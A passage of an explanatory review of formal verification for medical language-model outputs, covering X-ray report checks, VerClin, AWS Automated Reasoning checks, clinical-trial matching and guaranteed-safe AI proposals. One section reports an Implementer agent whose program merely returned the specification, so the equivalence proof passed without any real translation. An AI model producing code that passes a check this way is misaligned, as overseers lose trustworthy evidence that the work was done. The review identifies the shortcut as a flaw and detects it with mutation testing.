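A report that lists this blunted angle in its findings and gives "pneumonia" as its impression would contain two errors, a missed effusion and an unsupported diagnosis of pneumonia. Singh and colleagues also call unsupported diagnoses hallucinated, which goes too far because the patient may well have pneumonia, and the model may have detected the consolidation but left it out of the findings.

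The check doesn't need a radiologist's report for comparison, which is useful because there won't be one in practice. The usual automatic scores compare wording with such a report, and "blunted costophrenic angle" shares no words with "trace pleural effusion", even though the first can be a sign of the second. On the datasets that include radiologists' reports, most of these scores were close to zero for every model.

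### How many diagnoses had support

The team tested seven models on five datasets, with about 4,000 reports per model. They define soundness as the share of a model's diagnoses that follow from its findings. Mean soundness ranged from 0.9555 for Llava-Vicuna-7B to 0.9943 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so even the worst model seems to have given an unsupported diagnosis less than 5% of the time.

The published numbers don't fit that definition. The share it describes appears in the results under another name, precision, and ranges from 0.47 to 0.94. What the paper reports as soundness matches a different formula:

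1 − (unsupported diagnoses) / (all pairs of a report and a possible diagnosis)

Most of those pairs are diagnoses that the model never made and had no reason to make. The counts below, calculated from the published rates, show how much difference these pairs make.

| Per 1,000 pairs | Llava-Vicuna-7B | MedGemma-27B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 40 | 69 | 95 |
| Unsupported | 45 | 19 | 6 |
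| Missed | 161 | 28 | 127 |
| Correctly excluded | 754 | 884 | 772 |
| Published soundness | 0.956 | 0.981 | 0.994 |
| Diagnoses made that had support | 47% | 79% | 94% |
| Diagnoses forced by the findings that the model made | 20% | 71% | 43% |

More than half of Llava-Vicuna's diagnoses lacked support. By the published measure, a model that never diagnosed anything would score a perfect 1.

Singh and colleagues set a target of 0.99, which only Qwen3-VL-8B reached. They took the target from an Amazon team that does divide by all decisions, which may be how the two measures were confused. Qwen's result is good by either measure, but the model left out more than half of the diagnoses that followed logically from its own findings. Singh and colleagues describe Qwen as a conservative observer and MedGemma-27B as more balanced, and the counts support both descriptions.

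### Diagnoses that pass the check and are still wrong

The verdicts can be used to delete every unsupported diagnosis. After this filtering, soundness was 0.93 to 0.98 on CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, the two datasets with a list of correct diagnoses for each image. By definition, it should have been exactly 1, because all the remaining diagnoses follow from the findings.

The reason seems to be that the team counted errors on these datasets against the image labels instead of the findings. The results can be used to check this, because deleting correct diagnoses lowers both recall (the share of true diagnoses that the model reports) and the paper's measure of completeness. If both use the labels, dividing one drop by the other gives the share of pairs in which the patient has the disease, which must be the same for every model. It comes to about 0.21 for all seven models on CheXpert and about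 0.08 on NIH-CXR14. A diagnosis can therefore follow from the findings, pass the filter and still count as an error because it doesn't match the label.

Based on the same figures, an estimated 26% to 43% of the surviving diagnoses on CheXpert were right, depending on the model. Some of the disagreement could come from errors in the labels, since software extracted most of them from written reports. Still, the labels contradict most of these diagnoses, even though a solver had shown that they followed from the findings.

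Filtering raised precision and lowered recall for every model, though by very different amounts. MedGemma-27B shows both extremes.

| MedGemma-27B | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in precision (percentage points) | +0.2 | +17.8 |
| Change in recall (percentage points) | −6.0 | −3.3 |
| Wrong diagnoses removed (estimate) | 43% | 56% |
| Right diagnoses removed (estimate) | 42% | 9% |

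On NIH-CXR14, the filter removed wrong diagnoses at a higher rate than right ones. On CheXpert, it removed both at almost the same rate, so a diagnosis that the findings didn't support was barely more likely to be wrong than one they did. The two datasets have different labels and separate rule bases, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the labels from those of the rules.

*A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) defines an argument as valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true, and as sound if its premises are also true. (This meaning of "sound" differs from the one used earlier for verifiers.) Z3 tests only for validity. If the model reports a blunted angle that isn't on the image, that premise is false, but the conclusion that there is an effusion still follows. It also follows if the angle really is blunt because of scarring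 from an old infection, in which case the false premise is the rule that a blunted angle means an effusion. In either case, a doctor who trusted the passed check could order drainage of fluid that isn't there.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the findings, the translation and the rules are correct. They expect radiologists to confirm the findings and the solver to handle the deduction. This leaves the radiologist with the harder task, since it takes training to decide whether an angle is blunt but only one rule to get from there to "effusion".

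### Silence and contradiction

The translation step marks a finding as false unless the report clearly affirms it. Radiologists are expected to mention anything significant, so the team argues that silence means absence. This makes no difference if the rules only ask for findings to be present. It matters when a rule asks for one to be absent, as in this invented example:

opacity ∧ ¬volume_loss → pneumonia

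An opacity is a white area in the lung, and a loss of volume would suggest a partly collapsed lung rather than pneumonia. If the report mentions an opacity but not volume, the software asserts `¬volume_loss` and the solver concludes that pneumonia follows, so the omission counts as evidence for a diagnosis. If the software left `volume_loss` undecided, Z3 would allow for both possibilities, and pneumonia would no longer follow.

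Contradictions are more dangerous because they make everything follow. Suppose the rule base also contains

clear → normal

normal → ¬effusion

and a model writes the stock phrase "lungs are clear" before mentioning a blunted angle. The rules now imply both an effusion and no effusion, so no assignment satisfies them. Adding "no pneumonia" or "no fracture" doesn't change that. Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" each time, and every diagnosis on the list counts as supported. Contradictory assumptions about patients cause the same fault, as the first section described.

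The remedy is again to check first that the findings and rules are consistent, but the test that Singh and colleagues define checks the diagnosis without this step. Their rule bases can include constraints that make one diagnosis exclude another, so the findings and rules can be inconsistent. A simpler contradiction would not reach the solver. If a report calls the same angle blunt in one sentence and sharp in the next, the translation can record only one value.

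### VerClin and treatment advice

VerClin, a system for answering medical questions, handles both problems by using four truth values instead of two. In *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) let a statement about the patient be entailed, contradicted, both or unknown. A statement is unknown if the patient hasn't mentioned it, and "both" if the evidence conflicts. The conflict doesn't affect unrelated statements.

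A language model first extracts from each guideline the triggers, which describe when it applies and can be strong, moderate or weak, and the exclusions, which describe when it doesn't. The model also gives the guideline a priority, from critical to low. It then splits the patient's conversation into claims, each with a time, a person and the words that support it. A conventional program matches the claims to the triggers and exclusions.

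The paper illustrates this with an invented 52-year-old man who has had chest tightness on exertion for four days. His first blood test for heart damage is normal, and he asks whether he can go home. He is also slightly short of breath, has a sore left calf and has just spent 13 hours on a plane, which raises the possibility that a clot has traveled from his leg to his lungs. A simplified trigger for a guideline on clots could be

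journey ∧ (calf_pain ∨ leg_swelling) ∧ breathless

Nobody mentioned swelling, so *leg_swelling* is unknown, but the "or" needs only one entailed part. All three parts of the "and" are then entailed, so the guideline matches. If the trigger also required no recent chest injury, the result would be unknown because nobody mentioned one, whereas the X-ray checker would have treated the injury as absent.

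Exclusions are handled less cautiously. An exclusion blocks a guideline only if it is entailed, not if it is unknown. A guideline that recommends an anti-inflammatory for gout, with blood thinners as an exclusion, would still match a patient who never mentioned taking a blood thinner. Asking the patient about blood thinners first would be safer.

The program ranks the matches by adding points for priority (0 for critical to 3 for low) and for the trigger (0 for strong to 2 for weak), with the lowest totals first. A critical guideline with a weak trigger scores 2, so it ranks above a low-priority one with a strong trigger, which scores 3. This keeps a possible clot near the top even when the evidence is weak. Language models acting as specialists then judge whether each matched guideline suits the case, and each guideline needs only one approval.

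Finally, GPT-5.2 writes the answer with the accepted guidelines in its input. Fan and colleagues state that no checker or retry loop makes it follow them. An answer that violates a guideline therefore doesn't trigger a revision, and the formal part of VerClin controls only the model's input. The "refining" in the title refers to the rules. Before the final test, the team studied cases where the matching had failed, corrected the rules and definitions responsible, and then froze them.

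The evaluation compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with GPT-5.2 plus retrieval, which supplies the five most relevant guidelines as plain text. It used three benchmarks: HealthBench Hard, which has 1,000 difficult health conversations; HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks from clinicians; and a part of LLMEval-Med with 211 cases on reasoning, safety and ethics.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med subset |
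|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, default | 37.6 | 41.2 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.4 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

Most of the improvement on HealthBench Professional came from giving the model guidelines in any form. Retrieval added almost 29 points to the default score, and VerClin added another 4.5.

VerClin's guidelines came from the benchmarks' own material, including marking criteria, and the corrections to its rules came from failures on the same benchmarks. Fan and colleagues accept that their results measure fitted performance and don't show how VerClin would do on new kinds of question. The comparison with retrieval is fairer because retrieval used the same guidelines, but it didn't have the corrections. When the team removed the corrections from VerClin, its score on HealthBench Professional fell to 69.5,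 slightly below retrieval's. VerClin's whole advantage over retrieval on that benchmark may therefore depend on corrections based on its earlier failures there.

Removing the step in which a language model judges the conditions that the program left unknown caused the largest drop, to 65.6, and left many guidelines unresolved. The logic depends heavily on a language model's judgment of what the patient meant, and errors in that judgment directly affect the match.

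VerClin also did worse than retrieval at following instructions on HealthBench Hard and at medical research questions on HealthBench Professional. On LLMEval-Med, retrieval gave two more usable answers on reasoning and VerClin gave two more on safety and ethics. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the failures to find out whether the rules, the matching or the final answer caused them.

### Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial product

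Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a check that examines the finished answer. AWS announced its general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025). A customer uploads a document of rules, and language models translate it into logic. Experts can then read the result in structured English, test it and correct it.

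When a chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations, and by default all of them must agree before the check continues. An, Bayless and colleagues list the possible verdicts in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The table illustrates the main ones using two rules: warfarin is an anticoagulant, and nobody on an anticoagulant may take ibuprofen.

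| Chatbot's statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You take warfarin and no anticoagulants, so ibuprofen is fine." | Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| "You take warfarin, so ibuprofen is fine." | Invalid | The rules imply the opposite |
| "You take warfarin, so avoid ibuprofen." | Valid | The conclusion follows |
| "You have gout, so ibuprofen is fine." | Satisfiable | It depends on whether you take an anticoagulant |

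The software tests for "impossible" first, so contradictory premises can't make a statement valid. When the verdict is "satisfiable", it returns one scenario in which the statement is true and one in which it is false. This is often the most useful verdict, because the chatbot can use the difference between the scenarios to work out what to ask the patient. The product returns its verdict without blocking the answer, and the customer's software then shows the answer, rewrites it or asks a question.

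An and colleagues tested the check on 1,689 answers to questions about written policies, of which 1,131 were valid.

| Method | Valid answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| The same, with a single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| One language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) as judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% |

Soundness here is 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, so, as with the X-ray reports, a check that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the answers the product approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 8% for the language model. That is a much smaller improvement than "99.4%" might suggest, and the product approved only 15% of the valid answers. A hospital might accept that if a person handled the answers the product rejected.

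Solvers very rarely make mistakes on rules this simple, so the ten wrong approvals probably came from the translation. A mistranslation can be hard to notice because turning "greater than" into "less than" can leave the solver's verdict unchanged (*Beyond Solver Verdicts*, 2026).

A valid verdict also covers only what the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The check may pass this claim if no variable records whether the note is genuine. Similarly, a medical chatbot could write "avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin, or stop the warfarin for a few days." If the rules contain nothing about stopping warfarin, the check ignores the second half of this advice, even though stopping warfarin could cause a stroke.

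There is little evidence that anyone uses the product for treatment advice. The documentation recommends it for healthcare, among other regulated industries. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, a copy of a post by staff at AWS, which sells the product, states that healthcare organizations use it but names no hospital or clinic. The customers it describes in detail are Amazon's own logistics team, a carmaker and an education company. It also includes a design for software that helps hospitals comply with regulations, in which the language model can rewrite any item that fails the check up to three times. This design has the revision loop that VerClin lacks, but it produces compliance checklists rather than advice about patients.

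### Derivations that no independent program checks

All these systems use a conventional program to do the logic, but other projects ask the language model to write it out. The July 2026 preprint *Ensuring Inferential Reliability in Clinical LLMs* describes ISA, which gives Gemini 3.5 the inference rules of a formal proof system in its instructions. The model may use only facts from official drug leaflets.

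The proof system uses tableaux, which work by contradiction, much as a solver query does. To prove that a patient on warfarin should not take ibuprofen, one assumes the opposite and writes down everything known:

warfarin

warfarin → ¬ibuprofen

ibuprofen

The second line is true only if *warfarin* is false or *ibuprofen* is false, so the proof splits into two branches. The branch where *warfarin* is false contradicts the first line, and the branch where *ibuprofen* is false contradicts the third. Both branches close, so the assumption is impossible and the conclusion follows.

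Such a proof contains only pieces of the formulas it started with. If kidney disease appears halfway through but wasn't in those formulas, a reader can tell that the model added it. This makes the answers easier to inspect than ordinary prose. But a language model can still misapply the rules it is told to follow, and the preprint's abstract mentions no separate program that checks the result. Writing one should be fairly easy, since it would only have to confirm that each step matches a rule and each branch ends in a contradiction.

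In ISA's evaluation, a randomized crossover study, 26 pharmacy students analyzed one clinical case with ISA and with ordinary chatbots. They rated ISA higher for rigor, transparency, reliability and safety. These ratings show that students found ISA's answers more trustworthy, but a flawed derivation in formal notation might look trustworthy too.

Haibu MMIA borrows more of the vocabulary of proof. Zhang and Kong (2025), in *Haibu Mathematical-Medical Intelligent Agent*, call each task a theorem, the rules in the system's knowledge base axioms, and the log of its steps a proof. One language model splits the task into steps, another carries them out, and an "auditor", also a language model, reviews the log. Their published code does each part of the audit, such as checking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, by prompting a language model, so the system has no counterpart to the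 kernel of a proof assistant.

A language model can still be a good reviewer, as GPT-5.5 was in the CIV-Bench comparison. Zhang and Kong report that Haibu found more than 98% of the errors planted in synthetic administrative cases, such as insurance claims and hospital billing codes, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the correct ones. One planted error was a penicillin prescription for a patient with a recorded allergy, which a solver could catch with a single rule.

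They recognize that the auditor can be wrong and suggest running it several times. If each audit independently missed 2% of errors, three audits would all miss the same error 8 times in a million. But audits by the same model, or by models with similar training, are likely to miss the same errors, so the combined miss rate could be close to 2%.

Mistakes may also last longer in Haibu than in an ordinary chatbot. Once a chain of steps passes the audit, the system stores it as a theorem. For later tasks that look similar, a language model judges only whether the new case fits the stored pattern, without repeating the full audit. One mistaken approval could therefore affect every later case that matches it. Zhang and Kong estimate that reusing theorems this way cuts processing costs by about 85%. A proof assistant can reuse a theorem safely because its kernel has checked the theorem and also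 checks that it applies to the new case.

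## Errors in translating clinical text into logic

Researchers increasingly use language models to translate clinical text into logic, a practice called autoformalization. A translation error can produce a valid proof about the wrong rule.

Suppose a clinical trial accepts only adults, but the translation has age < 18 instead of age ≥ 18. If a developer writes screening software and proves that it meets this specification, the verifier will accept the proof even though the software admits only children. In a study described below, two language models produced these two conditions from the same trial's text.

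Such mistakes rarely trigger an error message, so code that runs is weak evidence that the translation is right. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a project that turned 3,796 guideline recommendations into decision trees. A language model then checked each tree for problems such as missing branches or a lack of support in the guideline, and 996 trees (26%) failed. The team converted the other 2,800 into code, and only seven failed tests of whether the code ran and matched its tree.

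### Two agents read the same criteria

Usually no correct translation is available for comparison. One alternative is to have translators work separately and check whether they agree, as AWS's Automated Reasoning checks do. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tests this approach on eligibility criteria from Chia, a public collection drawn from registered clinical trials. These criteria determine who may join a trial, not who gets a treatment, but they contain the same kinds of thresholds and exclusions as treatment rules.

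The agents wrote in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier that the GlucOS team used for insulin dosing.

1. One language model, the Specifier, reads the text literally and lists its numerical conditions, such as age ≥ 18. Joined with "and", they form a specification called MatchSpec.
2. Another language model, the Implementer, reads the same text with instructions to consider its clinical intent, and makes its own list.
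3. The Implementer writes a program that decides eligibility from its own list. It sees the names of the Specifier's variables but not the thresholds.
4. Dafny tries to prove that the program and MatchSpec give the same answer for every patient.

If MatchSpec has age ≥ 18 and the program has age > 18, the proof fails because the two differ for an 18-year-old.

In a pilot, both agents received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text, so they could not disagree about which facts it contained. The proof succeeded at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. The results were very different when each agent had to read the text for itself.

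| Specifier | Implementer | Documents compared | Proof succeeded | Conditions conflicted | Conditions were missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 83 | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 91 | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 96 | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

Even when the same model played both roles, the proof failed for about four documents in ten. Some of these failures are by design, since one agent had to read literally and the other could infer thresholds that the text only implied. The 59.3% therefore doesn't measure how consistently a model translates under a single set of instructions. The "conflicted" column also mixes large and small differences, from the reversed age limit to "over 18" against "at least 18".

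The newest pair did worse than the older model paired with itself. But the newest pair consisted of two different models and there was no answer key, so this result doesn't show that newer models translate less accurately. The drop from 53.0% to 14.3% when GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini swapped roles is also hard to interpret, because the models swapped reading instructions too, and either change could have caused the drop.

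The agents agreed less often on longer criteria. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the proof succeeded for 79% of documents with one to three conditions, 53% of those with four to seven, and 15% of those with eight or more. The first two figures are roughly consistent with the agents agreeing on each condition 89% of the time (0.89² ≈ 0.79 and 0.89^5.5 ≈ 0.53). At that rate, two translations of a guideline with 50 thresholds would fully match about three times in a thousand.

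Maji ran the whole experiment three times. The overall rates barely changed, but only 51% to 72% of documents, depending on the pair, had the same outcome every time. A single successful proof may therefore be partly due to chance.

A successful proof can also cover less than the full text. The Implementer's program can use only the variables that the Specifier found. If the Specifier misses a limit on kidney function, the program has no variable for it, and the proof can succeed even if the Implementer found the limit. In one document, the agents gave different names to the same measure of sleep apnea. This left body mass index (BMI) as the only condition on which they could be compared, but the document still counted as an agreement.

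### Mutation tests for proofs that succeed too easily

One of the Implementer's programs simply returned whatever MatchSpec returns. It included a comment that the text gave no numerical thresholds, so the Implementer's reading differed from the Specifier's. The proof was still valid because the program's output always matched MatchSpec's. Maji found the shortcut by searching the programs for the specification's name. Removing this case lowered the agreement for that pair from 14.3% to 13.2%.

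Mutation testing is a more general way to find empty proofs. Programmers use it to judge their tests by planting a small fault in a program and seeing whether any test fails. Applying it to a specification means changing part of the specification and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it didn't depend on that part.

Take the specification age ≥ 18 ∧ bmi < 40 and a program that applies the same two conditions. The proof should fail for each of these mutants:

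- age > 18 ∧ bmi < 40, because the program accepts an 18-year-old
- "true", which accepts everyone, because the program rejects a child
- "false", which accepts no one, because the program accepts some adults

The program that only calls MatchSpec would pass with all three, since its answers change along with the specification.

Mutation testing did expose another agreed specification, which no patient could satisfy. A program that rejects everyone meets this specification, but it also meets the mutant "false", so the proof doesn't distinguish the specification from the mutant. Maji reports this case separately and still counts it as an agreement. Without it, the agreement rate for that pair would be 51.8% instead of 53.0%.

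Of the 144 successful proofs, only these two failed the audits. Empty proofs were rare here, and ordinary disagreement between the two readings was a far larger problem.

Mutation testing can't detect a specification that is precise but wrong. If someone writes age < 18 for a trial of adults, changing it to age ≤ 18 makes the proof fail, as it should, so the specification passes the test. In the pilot, where the agents had no chance to disagree, the proofs also failed for every mutant.

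### A dialysis machine and an ambiguous limit

Disagreement between translations can point to unclear wording. Hall and Eiers (2026) use it this way in VERIMED, a system they describe in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood outside the body. Every translation uses the same 85 variables, such as whether the blood pump is running and how warm the dialysis fluid is.

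A language model translates each requirement five times, with a setting that makes its output more varied. Z3 then compares the translations in pairs. If A and B are two translations and C contains background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative, the solver tries to satisfy each of these formulas:

C ∧ A ∧ ¬B

C ∧ B ∧ ¬A

If both are unsatisfiable, translations A and B mean the same thing. Otherwise, the solver returns a machine state that one translation allows and the other forbids.

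The machine has to detect air in the blood before it reaches the patient. According to the requirements, the limit on the volume of air is 0.2 mL if the flow is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL if it is in the range of 200 to 400. The text doesn't settle which limit applies at exactly 200. With f for the flow and L for the limit, two possible readings of the 0.2 mL requirement are:

A: 0 ≤ f ≤ 200 → L = 0.2

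B: 0 ≤ f < 200 → L = 0.2

The formula A ∧ ¬B is unsatisfiable, because any values that satisfy A also satisfy B. But B ∧ ¬A has the solution f = 200 and L = 0.3. With this example from the solver, an engineer can address a vague worry about wording by deciding whether 0.3 mL of air is acceptable at 200 mL/min.

Including 200 in both ranges would be worse, because the limit at that flow would have to be both 0.2 and 0.3. As with the contradictory X-ray rules, every property would then hold at that flow. In VERIMED, the language model rewrote the requirements to put 200 in the lower range, which has the stricter limit.

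The five translations disagreed for 12 of the 64 requirements before the rewriting and agreed for all 64 afterward. This shows that the new wording is clear to the language model, but not that it has kept the author's meaning. One original requirement has a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume", but the rewritten version allows only the set rate. In another original, a separate sentence caps the volume the machine may pump backward at 400 mL. After rewriting, the cap applies only in one phase of treatment and under two further conditions. VERIMED shows the new text to the user, who could correct both changes, but the study doesn't measure how often users notice such changes.

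The solver also found two requirements whose triggers could never occur. One of them requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein line falls below a lower limit. Another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit at all times. The model takes both as true, so the pressure never falls below the limit and the alarm requirement is vacuously true, meaning that it holds even for a machine without an alarm. This seems to happen because the model treats a goal for the machine as a fact about the world. A simpler check, which combined each trigger with the background facts alone, had missed both cases.

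### Planted faults and repaired answers

Hall and Eiers also tested whether their translations reflected changes in meaning. They altered the wording of each requirement by hand, had the language model translate the altered text, and compared the result with the original translation. The solver found a difference in 63 of 64 cases, and in 249 of 256 cases in a separate test using faults based on reports to the US regulator. None of the 64 altered requirements contradicted the others, so a consistency check alone would have missed them all, including one that reversed what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid is too cold.

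These detection rates depend on having a correct original for comparison, which a team does not have if its first translation is wrong. The same problem limits the study's round-trip test, in which a language model turned the logic back into text and then into logic again. All 64 requirements kept the same meaning. But if the first translation had 20 instead of 200, the reconstructed text would probably have 20 as well, and the two logic versions would match.

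The solver's counterexamples also helped a language model correct its answers. The model answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation and could revise each rejected answer up to five times.

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Answers accepted in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was rejected | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% |
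| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

The counterexamples improve results considerably, but they nearly reveal the answer, because each answer marks a list of actions as true or false and the feedback shows which marks conflict with the requirements. Answers are also judged against the translated requirements, so if the translation is wrong, this procedure will teach the model the wrong answer.

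### When the record doesn't mention a fact

Translating patient records is also difficult because they leave so much out. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen if the translation leaves a missing value open. Its example uses the ECOG scale, which grades how far illness limits daily life, with 0 for someone fully active. A trial requires a grade of at least 3, meaning that the patient spends more than half the day in a bed or chair. The record has no grade, but it describes a man who walks independently and does his own shopping. Because the solver can assign any grade, it assigns one that meets the requirement and finds the formula satisfiable, and the system declares him eligible.

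One remedy is abduction, which here means inferring unstated facts from what the record contains. A language model infers that the man's grade is 0 or 1. Adding this makes the formula unsatisfiable, so the system correctly rejects him.

Researchers compared versions with and without abduction on 600 patient-trial pairs, half of which matched a patient with a trial they were eligible for. The table shows averages over three language models. Each year's data come from a different edition of a public benchmark.

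| Method | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Accuracy, 2023 | Eligible patients accepted, 2023 | Ineligible patients rejected, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.5% | 65.0% | 58.0% | 91.3% | 24.7% |
| With solver | 70.3% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| With solver and abduction | 69.1% | 73.7% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 75.7% |

Most of the gain came from the solver. Abduction added less than half a percentage point on average, though it helped more when the team removed clues from records that both versions had handled correctly. On those records, accuracy fell to 98.0% with abduction and 91.5% without it.

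On the 2022 data, the solver version with abduction rejected 43% of eligible patients, and the version without it rejected 41%. Without abduction, a missing value can't cause a rejection, because the solver can always assign a value that fits. The 41% rejected without abduction must therefore have been rejected for other reasons, such as a mistranslated criterion, an invented fact, an incorrect benchmark label, or code that never ran.

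VERDICT, the trial-matching system in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, labels each value by its source. A value is "observed" if the patient's record supports it, "imputed" if a written policy supplied it, and "unresolved" otherwise. A hospital's policy might be to assume that a patient has no cancer if the record mentions none, but to leave a missing kidney test result unresolved. The solver may still choose a convenient value for that result, but the value then appears in the list of assumptions that comes with each decision.

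VERDICT with GPT-5-mini was right on 83.8% of 363 pairs from the 2021 benchmark. This isn't directly comparable with the results above, since the samples and language models differ. The team traced each of the 59 errors by hand.

| Cause of the disagreement with the benchmark | Cases |
|---|---|
| A missing fact filled in differently from what the benchmark implied | 31 |
| The benchmark judged relevance rather than strict eligibility | 14 |
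| Mistranslation | 10 |
| A criterion that no patient record could settle | 3 |
| Missing text in the trial description | 1 |

How to treat missing information in a patient's record therefore mattered more than mistranslation. The paper acknowledges that this is partly a question of values. A policy that counts every undocumented requirement as unmet will exclude more patients with sparse records, who often have less regular access to care.

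Few mistranslations changed a decision, but the translations contained other errors. In a separate audit, another language model judged 328 of 348 criteria (94.3%) from 40 trials to be fully correct. Trials had almost nine criteria on average, so if errors fell at random, only about 60% of trials would have had no faulty criterion. Many faults don't affect a particular patient. For example, a missing upper age limit makes no difference to a 40-year-old.

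### Which checks catch which errors

In the audit of VERDICT, eight of the 20 faulty criteria had the wrong nesting or conditional structure, seven mishandled a negation, four left out a condition and one changed a condition's meaning. In at least four of the 40 trials, the translation also lost part of a range, so that "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". Negation is easy to get wrong in eligibility criteria because the translator has to turn exclusions around. "Exclude patients under 18" has to become age ≥ 18, and a translator who copies the condition unchanged gets the reversed age limit described at the start of this section.

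Mismatched units cause similar trouble because a solver compares only the numbers. A laboratory may report a platelet count of 110, meaning 110,000 per microliter. If the trial's minimum is written as 100,000, the solver will reject a patient who qualifies.

The mix of errors depends on the text. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that turns guidelines into decision support run by a language model, found that difficulties with negation and temporal reasoning vary between guidelines. This is plausible because advice on back pain often depends on how many weeks the pain has lasted, while other guidelines rely mainly on laboratory values.

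The table lists the main errors alongside three checks: an independent second translation, a counterexample shown to a clinician, and a mutation test. None of these studies measured how often clinicians recognize a mistranslation from a counterexample, so the counterexample column is a judgment based on what the example would show them.

| Error | Example | Independent translation | Counterexample shown to a clinician | Mutation test |
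|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold or unit | "At least 18" becomes "over 18" | Yes, if the readings differ | Yes, if the patient is 18 | No |
| "And" for "or" | "Under 18 or over 65" becomes "under 18 and over 65" | Yes, if the readings differ | Yes, if it shows a patient wrongly turned away | Sometimes, as here, where no patient can qualify |
| Lost exception or limit | "Aged 18 to 65" becomes "at least 18" | Yes, if one reading keeps the limit | Only if the patient happens to be over 65 | No |
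| Lost time limit | "Stroke in the past three months" becomes "stroke" | Not if the variables can't express time | Only if the clinician asks when the stroke was | No |
| Unknown read as false | No mention of a blood thinner becomes "takes none" | Not if both translators use the same default | Yes, if the example marks the value as assumed | No |
| Vacuous truth | A specification that no patient can meet | Not if both readings contain the same contradiction | No, because the solver finds no counterexample | Yes |

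Independent translation covers the most kinds of error and is cheap. All of Maji's calls to language models cost about $5. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens both independent translation and Haibu's repeated audits. Agreement between translations is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement, which proves that at least one translation does not match the text or that the text is unclear.

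Time limits are especially easy to lose because the logic often cannot express them. Hall and Eiers describe only the pump's current state, so a requirement that it "stops and remains stopped" becomes a condition on whether it is running now. Qu and colleagues audited cases where their solver-based system with abduction disagreed with a language model reasoning in ordinary prose. The solver-based system did much better when a patient was close to a threshold, but in all nine cases that the audit linked to temporal reasoning, the language model was right and the solver-based system was wrong.

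Some errors escape all three checks, such as the omission of the spinal fluid test from the encoded guideline for infants with fever. A second translator given the same list of variables would also have had to leave the test out, no counterexample could have included it, and a mutation test can only alter conditions already in the encoding. Spot checks compare a sample of translations with the original text, as the chest X-ray study did with 100, but they miss errors outside the sample.

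## What a proof leaves for clinical evidence and regulators

Even with a perfect translation, a theorem about treatment depends on a model of the patient, and a solver can't check that model against a living body. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have debated how much proofs can establish about the physical world. Most of them have much more powerful systems in mind than a dosing program, but they keep returning to biology because bodies are so hard to model.

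### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim in *Provably Safe Systems*, that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control AI systems more capable than people. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. If a system supplied a safety proof with each action it recommended, a simple program could check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the system itself. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to refuse to run any software that lacks a safety proof. AI would write most of the code and proofs, and people would keep control of the specification.

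They compare this with drug approval, in which a company must prove to experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug meets safety standards. The company does this with trials rather than a mathematical proof, and trials can show that a drug helps even if nobody knows how it works. A trial gives an estimate about real people, with a margin of error, while a mathematical proof has no margin of error but is about a model. A dosing system could easily have a valid proof and do badly in a trial, or do well in a trial and fail verification.

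*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Tegmark and Omohundro also signed, gives a more careful version. A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The last column of the table roughly places the vancomycin study on their scales.

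| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | Vancomycin study |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 5: none needed, because the requirement holds in every possible world | 3: equations that experts can audit |
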